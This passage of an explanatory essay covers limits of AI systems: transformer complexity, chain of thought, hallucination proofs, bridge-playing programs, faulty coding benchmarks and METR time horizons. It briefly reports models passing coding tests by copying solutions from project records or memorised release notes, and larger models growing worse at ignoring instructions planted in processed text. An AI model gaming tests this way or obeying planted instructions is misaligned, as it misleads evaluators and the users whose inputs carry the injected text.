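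Parity is in TC⁰, but solving a system of linear equations probably isn't, so a transformer probably can't solve one reliably in one pass. This conclusion depends on an unproved conjecture that most computer scientists believe. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs and doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

They suggest that the limit comes from parallelism, the ability to process a whole text at once, which makes it practical to train very large models. If they are right, any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

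### Parity one bit at a time

The string 11010011 contains five ones, so its parity is odd. A transformer could work this out in one pass by averaging the bits, which gives 5/8, or 0.625, and then checking whether that average means an odd number of ones. Averages of 0.5 and 0.75 would both mean an even number. With 1,000 bits, the network would have to give opposite answers for averages of 0.500 and 0.501. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes a shortcut like this, in which part of the network memorises which totals are odd.

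If the network can write down a running answer, the problem becomes much easier:

| Bit read | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far (1 = odd) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. The network changes its running answer when it reads a one and keeps it when it reads a zero, whether the string has eight bits or 8,000.

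Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why training rarely finds the one-pass solution even though it exists. They prove that on long strings, tiny changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will usually ruin its answers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it is unlikely to find such an isolated solution.

Their experiments agree with the proof. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and the solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer, while solutions for telling whether ones outnumber zeros did not. When the network wrote down the running parity, its solution remained robust even at about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) finds that multiplication and finding a median are similarly sensitive to their input.

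Language models do make mistakes on these tasks. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, without tools. It gave the correct parity for all 30 strings of up to four bits but got the five-bit string 11000 wrong. It also correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 but got 127 times 82 wrong.

The proofs concern long inputs and allow a network to handle five bits easily, so these mistakes don't confirm them. The cause may be simpler, such as the model receiving 11000 as one or two tokens instead of five separate digits.

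### How much written steps add

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a chain of 1,000 tokens allows 1,000 passes in a row. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the model's abilities grow with the length of the chain. The last row of the table comes from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

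| Written steps allowed | Rough number for 1,000 tokens of input | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | 10 | Perhaps slightly more |
| Linear | 1,000 | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input |
| Polynomial | 1 million, if steps grow with the square of the input | Every problem solvable in polynomial time |
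| Unlimited | No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

Proofs of what a transformer can do assume slightly idealised networks and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A million written steps would also be expensive, so a limit that disappears in theory may remain in practice until computing becomes cheaper.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask whether these limits affect typical inputs or only rare ones. If no one-pass network can solve every case of a problem, one might still solve all but a tiny fraction. They therefore tested a problem on which, for long inputs, a single pass should do no better than guessing. In effect, an object starts in one of 60 orientations, and the network has to name its final orientation after a series of rotations. (This limit also depends on an unproved conjecture.)

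Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after each rotation solved series of every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 options. Without written steps, a two-layer network could follow about eight rotations, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. More layers would close this gap of scale for any particular length, but a network with a fixed number of layers should still fail on a long enough series, so the single pass is a limit of method.

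A model that can write out steps may still not use them well. He and colleagues described the same puzzle in words to Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, but no more than 7.5% on longer series. Without the chain, it was right at most 3% of the time.

Erasing the chain also lowered four downloadable models' scores on sets of mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a limit, because nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems in a single pass. These models had learned to rely on their written reasoning, and a model trained differently might need it less.

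### What gradient training can learn

A network may be able to represent a solution without being able to learn it. Most neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose each example has 30 random bits, and the correct answer is the parity of an unknown subset of them. There are 2³⁰ possible subsets, or about a billion. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity y is simply the product of the bits in the hidden subset. Let f be the network's output, and let g measure how much f changes when one particular weight changes. With half the squared error as the measure of error, the gradient for that weight is:

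gradient = average of (f × g) − average of (y × g)

Only the second term contains information about the hidden subset. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of the possible inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and a single quantity g can't correlate strongly with many of them. If the average of g² is 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2³⁰ parities add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore no more than about 1/√2³⁰, or 1/32,768. Detecting a signal that small above the random variation between examples takes about a billion examples, and each additional bit doubles that number.

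*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct. The proof holds for any network design, so a deeper or wider network does not help. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the result to a wider class of problems, but only if nobody chooses the distribution of inputs carefully, because the right training examples can strengthen the signal. There are also far fewer possible parities when the hidden subset has only two or three bits, and Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn these well.

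The proof also assumes that the program learns only from averaged, approximate gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 result doesn't rule out learning parity by stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, which uses a few examples at a time. A suitable algorithm can work out the parity from the gradients on individual examples.

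The difficulty is a limit of the method, because other methods find the hidden subset easily. Suppose there are three bits, and the examples are 110 with the answer odd, 011 with the answer odd, and 111 with the answer even. The first and third examples differ only in the third bit, yet their answers differ, so the third bit must be in the subset. The second and third examples show in the same way that the first bit is in it. The second bit can't be, because 110 would then have an even answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits.

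Gradient training can also succeed if the examples include the intermediate steps. A program can find the parity of eight bits by combining them in pairs to get four results, then two, then one. With 30 bits, each of the first steps has only 435 possible pairs, so the correct pair produces a clear signal. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves that a network can learn from such examples in a number of updates that grows only polynomially. Kim and Suzuki prove that a simple transformer can learn in a single update if it receives the correct intermediate results during training.

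But whoever writes those intermediate results has to know which bits are in the hidden subset. The networks that learned Nim from correct replies had similar help. Kim and Suzuki also show that a transformer can learn quickly without being given the correct result at each step of its chain, if it uses additional data to check its own steps. But in their model, the training still scores the intermediate results. These proofs show that good teaching can remove the difficulty, but they don't show how a program would discover the steps by itself.

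### Must language models fabricate?

Language models sometimes state false things fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no language model used as a general problem solver can avoid it completely. They define a hallucination as any difference between the model's answer and the correct one, where the correct answers can come from any function that a computer could calculate.

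Proofs of this kind use a diagonal argument. They start with a list of models that a computer can generate, and number the possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. Training the models on more data produces different models, but the same construction works against them.

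The theorem covers a very wide range of systems. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from it that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and need outside help, such as a system that looks up documents. Looking things up may well reduce mistakes, but the theorem gives no special reason to expect this. A model with a fixed library of documents is still a computer program, so the diagonal argument applies to it too. The argument also applies to a person whose answers we could list in advance.

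The definition of hallucination is also so broad that a model counts as hallucinating when it answers "I don't know", because it has not given the correct answer. And the proof doesn't show that anybody would ask the questions a model gets wrong.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply to this kind of proof, argues that it can't explain the problems people have with language models in practice. Errors can be both inevitable and negligible. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th makes infinitely many different mistakes, but users would encounter one only about once in a million questions.

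Real questions are less concentrated than that, since people often ask about obscure facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a statistical argument about errors that users do encounter. They asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. They show that the usual training goals would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. Their analysis also covers models that reason or search for documents, and it doesn't depend on the transformer design.

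Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If a model's training text doesn't include a person's birthday, a million other birthdays in that text won't help it predict the date. But text about birthdays nearly always includes a date, so a model trained to produce similar text will tend to include one too, and a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

An earlier version of this argument, by Kalai and Vempala, used a narrower definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier version counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text could contain it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The earlier version also covers only text that a model produces without being asked a question, whereas the 2025 analysis includes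 questions.

Unlike the theorem of Xu and colleagues, the argument of Kalai and colleagues allows a model to abstain. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how people score the answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for guessing is p − k(1 − p), so guessing pays when:

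p > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers lose no points, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Training and testing that reward guesses therefore naturally lead models to fabricate answers, and developers could reduce this by changing the rewards.

Abstaining has a drawback, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never fabricates but is useless. The scoring rule helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. These are serious practical difficulties, but neither proves that fabrication must continue at any particular rate.

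### Perfect play with a partner

Proofs about games concern how much calculation perfect play requires. Suppose two bridge partners each hold one of ten kinds of hand and make one of five bids. Each partner has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, ways to assign a bid to every kind of hand. The pair therefore has about 95 trillion combinations of strategies, and adding one more kind of hand for each partner multiplies that by 25.

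*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that no method can always avoid this kind of explosion. Finding the best joint plan for two or more cooperating players who each see only part of the situation is "NEXP-complete", so no algorithm can solve all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Unlike the limits on transformers, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

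*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the additional difficulty to the lack of shared knowledge. A single player with incomplete information can summarise what they know as a set of probabilities and plan from that. Two partners have different information, so each also has to consider what the other might believe. If they could show each other everything they saw, which the rules of bridge forbid, the problem would become no harder than planning for one player.

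The theorem is still weak evidence about whether a program could beat expert bridge pairs. It concerns the hardest problems in a very large class, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies useful kinds of cooperative problem that algorithms can solve perfectly in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that bridge is that easy. The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as problems get larger, whereas bridge always uses 52 cards.

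More importantly, the theorem concerns perfect play, and a program can beat experts without playing perfectly. Libratus beat professionals at poker without solving the game. But poker has no partners, so this doesn't show that good strategies for cooperating are easy to find.

### Which limits bind people too?

| Task | A network in one pass, or trained only on final answers | A system with written steps and tools | People |
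|---|---|---|---|
| Following a long series of rotations | Limited | Not limited, given enough steps | Limited at a glance, but not with pencil and paper |
| Finding a large hidden subset from parities | Limited when it learns from averaged gradients | Not limited, because it can solve the equations | Not limited, if they solve the equations |
| Answering every computable question correctly | Limited | Limited | Limited |
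| Knowing a fact that no available source contains | Limited, but it can abstain | Limited, but it can abstain | Limited, but they can abstain |
| Planning perfectly for every cooperative game | Limited | Limited | Limited |

The first two rows list limits on a component or a way of training it. People have similar limits when they work without aids, and Hahn compares the transformer's difficulties with the trouble people have understanding deeply nested clauses. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most readers need to take it apart on paper. If people are allowed paper, it is unfair to treat a model's failure without it as permanent.

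The last three rows apply to whole systems, however many tools they use, but they also apply to people, so none of these proofs shows that machines must remain behind people. To show that, a proof would have to establish that people can do something no computer can. The diagonal argument doesn't establish this, because it works equally well against anyone whose answers a computer could predict.

The lack of such a proof is not evidence that machines will catch up soon. No theorem rules out a model following nine rotations with a chain of thought, yet Qwen3-32B usually failed to do so. In bridge, the known theorems don't rule out a program that beats every expert pair, but they don't show how to build one.

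## Which tests tell a lasting gap from a temporary one?

No theorem settles how long people will stay ahead at bridge, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Four tests are useful here. They can't predict when a gap will close, but they can show what would have to change to close it:

1. Check that the score measures the ability in question.
2. Plot the score against model size, computing and date.
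3. Change one thing about the system and see whether the score moves.
4. Find out how much effort people have put in.

Checking the score comes first because any curve or experiment that relies on a faulty score is also unreliable. For bridge, the tests suggest that the gap remains mainly because researchers have neglected the game. They also point to a limitation in current methods, since the leading bidding programs receive no information about what their opponents' bids mean.

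### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, which could have been the first sign of a limit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave the function any other name would fail.

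That makes 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the set. A model that solved all the others would have scored about 84%, so the best models had very little room to improve.

Faults in a test can raise scores too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the software's release notes, which described the change it had to make.

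OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass. Those tasks and the sound ones together make up only 75–77% of the set, so the best model must also have passed some tasks that reviewers considered too strict, unclear or misleading.

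A model that does well on a coding test may have guessed well or remembered the answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped one popular coding test because some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

An audit can also mislead. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the earlier benchmark, chosen because o3 often failed them, so its reviewers were likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find ones that were too lenient. It helps if someone else checks the whole set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checks all of the newer benchmark and judges 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable.

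### Did reasoning collapse, or did the models run out of room?

It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or the test prevents it from showing that ability. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-publicised study from Apple, tested language models trained to reason at length on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

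The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks and soon reached about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models had run out of room or had stopped early to avoid an overlong answer. Lawsen also found a mistake in another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the models had scored zero for not solving it. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Claude wrote most of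 the reply and Lawsen intended it as satire. The objection about the boat was nevertheless correct.

The objection that the models lacked room to write out their answers is easy to check. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

| Disks | Moves needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
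| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The models therefore had too little room for 13 disks but plenty for eight. Stopping early doesn't explain the failures at eight disks either. Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move usually came around move 40 of 255. They dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river puzzles with six or more pairs, but stood by their other results, partly because the models mostly failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

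In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable river puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-seat boat but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. These results come from one model and ten attempts at each puzzle, but they suggest that each side of the dispute was partly right.

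Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied to machines a distinction between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. The programs suggest that the models knew the method, while the lists of moves show that they couldn't reliably carry it out. Which result matters more depends on whether we want to know if a model knows how to solve the puzzle or if we can trust it with a long task. (The models may simply have remembered the program, since it is a common textbook exercise.)

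People can explain away almost any failure as a problem of performance rather than competence. To support that explanation, a researcher should name the obstacle, remove it and see whether the score rises. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed answer length as an obstacle in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the model still failed at about the same number of disks.

### Reading the curve

A score that keeps rising as the model grows suggests that the gap comes from a lack of scale. If the score stays flat, that suggests a limit in the method, but the test may also be too hard or too easy to show improvement.

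An all-or-nothing score can hide steady gains. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate the longest task the model will complete half the time, about ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Steps completed half the time |
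|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Improving a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. On a test of 100 steps, a model with 95% accuracy per step would succeed less than 1% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy about 37% of the time. Someone who saw only the 100-step results might think a new ability had suddenly appeared.

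The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult, which isn't true of the Hanoi results. One mistake every 40 moves would spoil more than half of five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those, so its error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the probability a model gives each correct token can rise smoothly while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply.

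Some jumps remain even when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a test on two sets of multiple-choice questions in which the usual right-or-wrong score was replaced with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and with another measure that gives partial credit. Both measures began to improve only after the model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. So even with a finer measure, scores that stay flat near zero are weak evidence that a method has failed.

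*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports the results of a prize for tasks on which larger models do worse. This may happen because the task contains an easier one, which the model does instead. For example, when asked which of several foods is not a fruit, a small model might guess at random, a larger one might pick the food it most associates with "fruit", and a still larger one might take the "not" into account. As models grew, the score would fall and then rise in a U-shaped curve.

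*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 Inverse Scaling Prize tasks tested, performance fell as models grew, then rose again in larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, the curve became U-shaped or flat for every task that had shown inverse scaling, so some of the decline probably came from models misunderstanding the task.

Performance that improves with model size can also start to decline. As models grew, they first got better and then worse at ignoring instructions planted in text they were only supposed to process. They may have gotten worse because they had become better at following instructions in general, including ones they should ignore.

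The result also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), longer reasoning reduced accuracy on some specially designed tasks but not on standard arithmetic tests. It made little difference on the prize tasks, where larger models had done worse. A curve plotted against date combines the effects of changes in size, training and software with those of any answers the models have memorised, so it can help predict whether a gap will close but can't show why.

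### Changing one thing at a time

Sinha and colleagues separated the ability to plan a task from the ability to carry it out. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models in the same family went more turns without a mistake, so part of the shortfall was due to model size.

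The researchers then altered the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes they added, the more new mistakes the model made, and larger models had the same problem. Written reasoning solved it and also let models do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The remaining shortfall was therefore largely due to models answering immediately.

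Changing the method also overcame the difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that treats each move as a separate task. It generates several answers for each move and accepts the first to lead the others by a set number of votes. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

Suppose a model gets 99% of single moves right, and the system accepts a move once it is four votes ahead. If the mistakes are independent, the system accepts a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, so it has about a 99% chance of completing the puzzle. Without voting, it would almost certainly fail. The collapse at eight disks therefore came from asking for the whole solution at once. But the researchers had to split the task into steps for the model, which is much harder with a task that nobody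 fully understands. Voting also helps less if the model tends to repeat a mistake.

The table shows what different experiments can reveal.

| Change that raises the score | What it suggests | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data or a larger model | Gap of scale | Larger Qwen3 models kept a running total for longer | The gains may stop beyond the sizes tested |
| More thinking time | Gap of scale, or a limit of method if the system had to answer immediately before | DeepSeek with and without written reasoning | Longer reasoning can also make answers worse |
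| A tool | Limit of the model working alone | A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi | The tool may do all the difficult work |
| A different representation | Limit of method | Nim networks that also saw the previous board | The researchers may have built part of the solution into the input |

If none of these changes helps, the limit may be one that no method can remove, or people may not have found the right change yet. Only a proof can show that no method can remove it.

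### Measuring effort

The age of a gap is weak evidence that it will last if hardly anyone has tried to close it. Relevant factors include how many researchers have tried, how much computing they used, and how much money a solution would make. It also matters whether a program can get a quick and reliable score for each attempt, because learning is much harder without one.

Spending is an imperfect test of whether a gap will last. At Stratego, a project costing millions of dollars fell short of the best human players, and a much cheaper one later beat them. A large effort that fails therefore shows only that the methods it tried were not good enough. Published results can also mislead, since companies rarely publish failed attempts.

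### Applying the tests to bridge

The measurements in bridge are poor. No program has played experts in a match long enough to show how far behind it is, and researchers mostly test bidding against WBridge5. Kita and colleagues needed a day to play 1,000 deals against it, because the program was made for people to use on a screen. At that speed, detecting an improvement of 0.1 IMPs a deal would take nearly 12 days, since it requires about 11,600 deals.

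Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how bidding improves across a wide range of computing power. The best published margin over WBridge5 rose by nearly half between 2020 and 2024, but the research groups used different methods, so the increase is little evidence of the effect of scale. In card play, the benefit of sampling more deals levels off at about 100, which suggests that the method itself limits performance.

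Experiments with bidding programs suggest that the training method matters. Tian and colleagues improved their program more by searching for changes to both partners' bids than by training it for longer. When Kita and colleagues left out the imitation stage, they doubled the self-play to compensate, but the program still lost to WBridge5. However, doubling the self-play is a very small test of scale.

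The clearest limit of method is in the input to Kita and colleagues' network. None of its 480 yes-or-no values describes what the opponents' bids mean, and more training can't supply that information.

We can estimate the computing effort from the details of Kita and colleagues' training. Their network has about 3.7 million adjustable weights. In self-play it made about 2.6 billion bidding decisions and trained on each one ten times. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so the total is:

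3.7 million × 6 × 26 billion ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations

A graphics processor that sustained ten trillion operations a second would finish in about 17 hours. (This leaves out the cost of the double-dummy results, which came from an existing set of 12.5 million deals.)

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate AlphaZero's practice games, and the training for Go took about 13 days. Each chip could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, the chips would have performed about 5 × 10²² operations, more than 80,000 times the figure for the bridge program. The comparison is rough, partly because the chips used less precise arithmetic, but no reasonable correction would remove the difference.

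Researchers reached the best published margin over WBridge5 with very little computing, though this doesn't prove that more would help. Kita and colleagues describe their program as a simple combination of existing methods with nothing designed specially for bridge. We would expect rapid progress with known methods if people had neglected the task.

Some players blame a lack of money for the weakness of bridge programs. One of them, in the forum thread *Has AI solved Bridge AI*, suspects that programs could reach world class. Another recalls that Bridge Base Online bought the bridge program GIB around 2005 and has since made only bug fixes and a few improvements. This evidence is informal, but a company with strong commercial reasons to build an expert program would probably have done more in 20 years.

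A team of copies of one program would not have to bid with strangers, which weakens the rival explanation that communication between partners makes bridge unusually difficult. The team would still have to understand its opponents' bids and explain its own. That is a real obstacle, but it is narrower than learning to cooperate with any partner, and few researchers have worked on it.

Neglect therefore explains the remaining gap better than communication does. If communication were the main reason, we would expect serious attempts at the whole game to have failed because of it, and there seem to have been none. However, money alone would not be enough. Today's bidding networks, if trained for longer but not given their opponents' agreements, would probably still struggle against experts who use unfamiliar conventions.

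### What would prove each diagnosis wrong?

| Diagnosis | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | A capable, well-funded team will beat expert pairs within a few years, using mostly known methods | Several such teams try the whole game and still lose fair matches |
| Gap of scale | Training an existing bidding program with 100 times as much computing will make it clearly stronger against varied opponents | The larger program gains less than 0.1 IMPs a deal |
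| Limit of method | Describing the opponents' conventions to a program will help it more than extra training will | A program without this information beats experts who use conventions it has never met |
| Limit in principle | No program will ever beat the best pairs | One program wins a long, fair match |

The neglect prediction will be the hardest to test, because someone has to fund the attempt. A limit in principle is the least likely of the four, since it would have to apply to programs but not to expert human players.

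The scale prediction would be much easier to test. Kita and colleagues have published their code, and 100 times their training would take about 70 days on the graphics processor in the earlier estimate, or about a day on 70 such processors. The test would also need stronger and more varied opponents than WBridge5, so that the program couldn't improve its score just by learning one opponent's weaknesses.

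## Which limitations outside games look likely to last?

Outside games, current AI systems fail unpredictably at long tasks, make up facts, learn little on the job and handle unfamiliar objects clumsily. The last two limitations look most likely to persist, because learning on the job seems to need a new method and dexterity needs data that accumulates slowly. Reliability is improving fastest, though mainly on tasks whose results a computer can check.

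### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the method has three steps:

1. Skilled people do each task, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
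3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed.

The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model takes, which is usually much less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

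Even people close to the measurements underestimated this. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about one work week. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her forecasts for software looked "much too conservative".

The longest estimates are very uncertain, however. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the plausible range was five to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest available. Cotra adds that the collection contained few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long people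 would need for them.

METR (2026) had already enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 that January. By May it had warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the new figures come from a partly different test.

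### What a 50% success rate leaves out

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a measure that allows failure half the time doesn't show whether a system is reliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that the models have far more room to improve when they must succeed 80% or 95% of the time.

The difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Claude Mythos Preview, a few months later, the figures were about 16 hours and four hours. (The 80% figure comes from Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.)

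Two points are enough to draw the whole curve. Let h be the 50% horizon, t the length of a task and p the chance of success. METR's kind of curve has the form:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵇ

The exponent b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5, an 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (289 / 27)ᵇ and b is about 0.58. For Mythos Preview, b is 1.

| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
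|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 16 hours |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 4 hours |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 2 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 7 seconds | 10 minutes |

The last two rows are only illustrations, because a slight change in b would change them greatly. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but nobody has checked.

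The curve also hints at why models fail. If a model were equally likely to make a mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, it was less than a tenth. Random mistakes therefore can't explain all the failures, and there must also be fairly short tasks that the model can't do.

METR found the same mixture in GPT-5. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on that last group. If it could try every task three times and always recognise a correct result, its overall success rate would rise only from 50% to 62.5%. More attempts would never raise it above two-thirds. Voting, which worked on the Tower of Hanoi, can correct slips but doesn't help when the model lacks the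 skill a task needs.

### The same kind of model in an office

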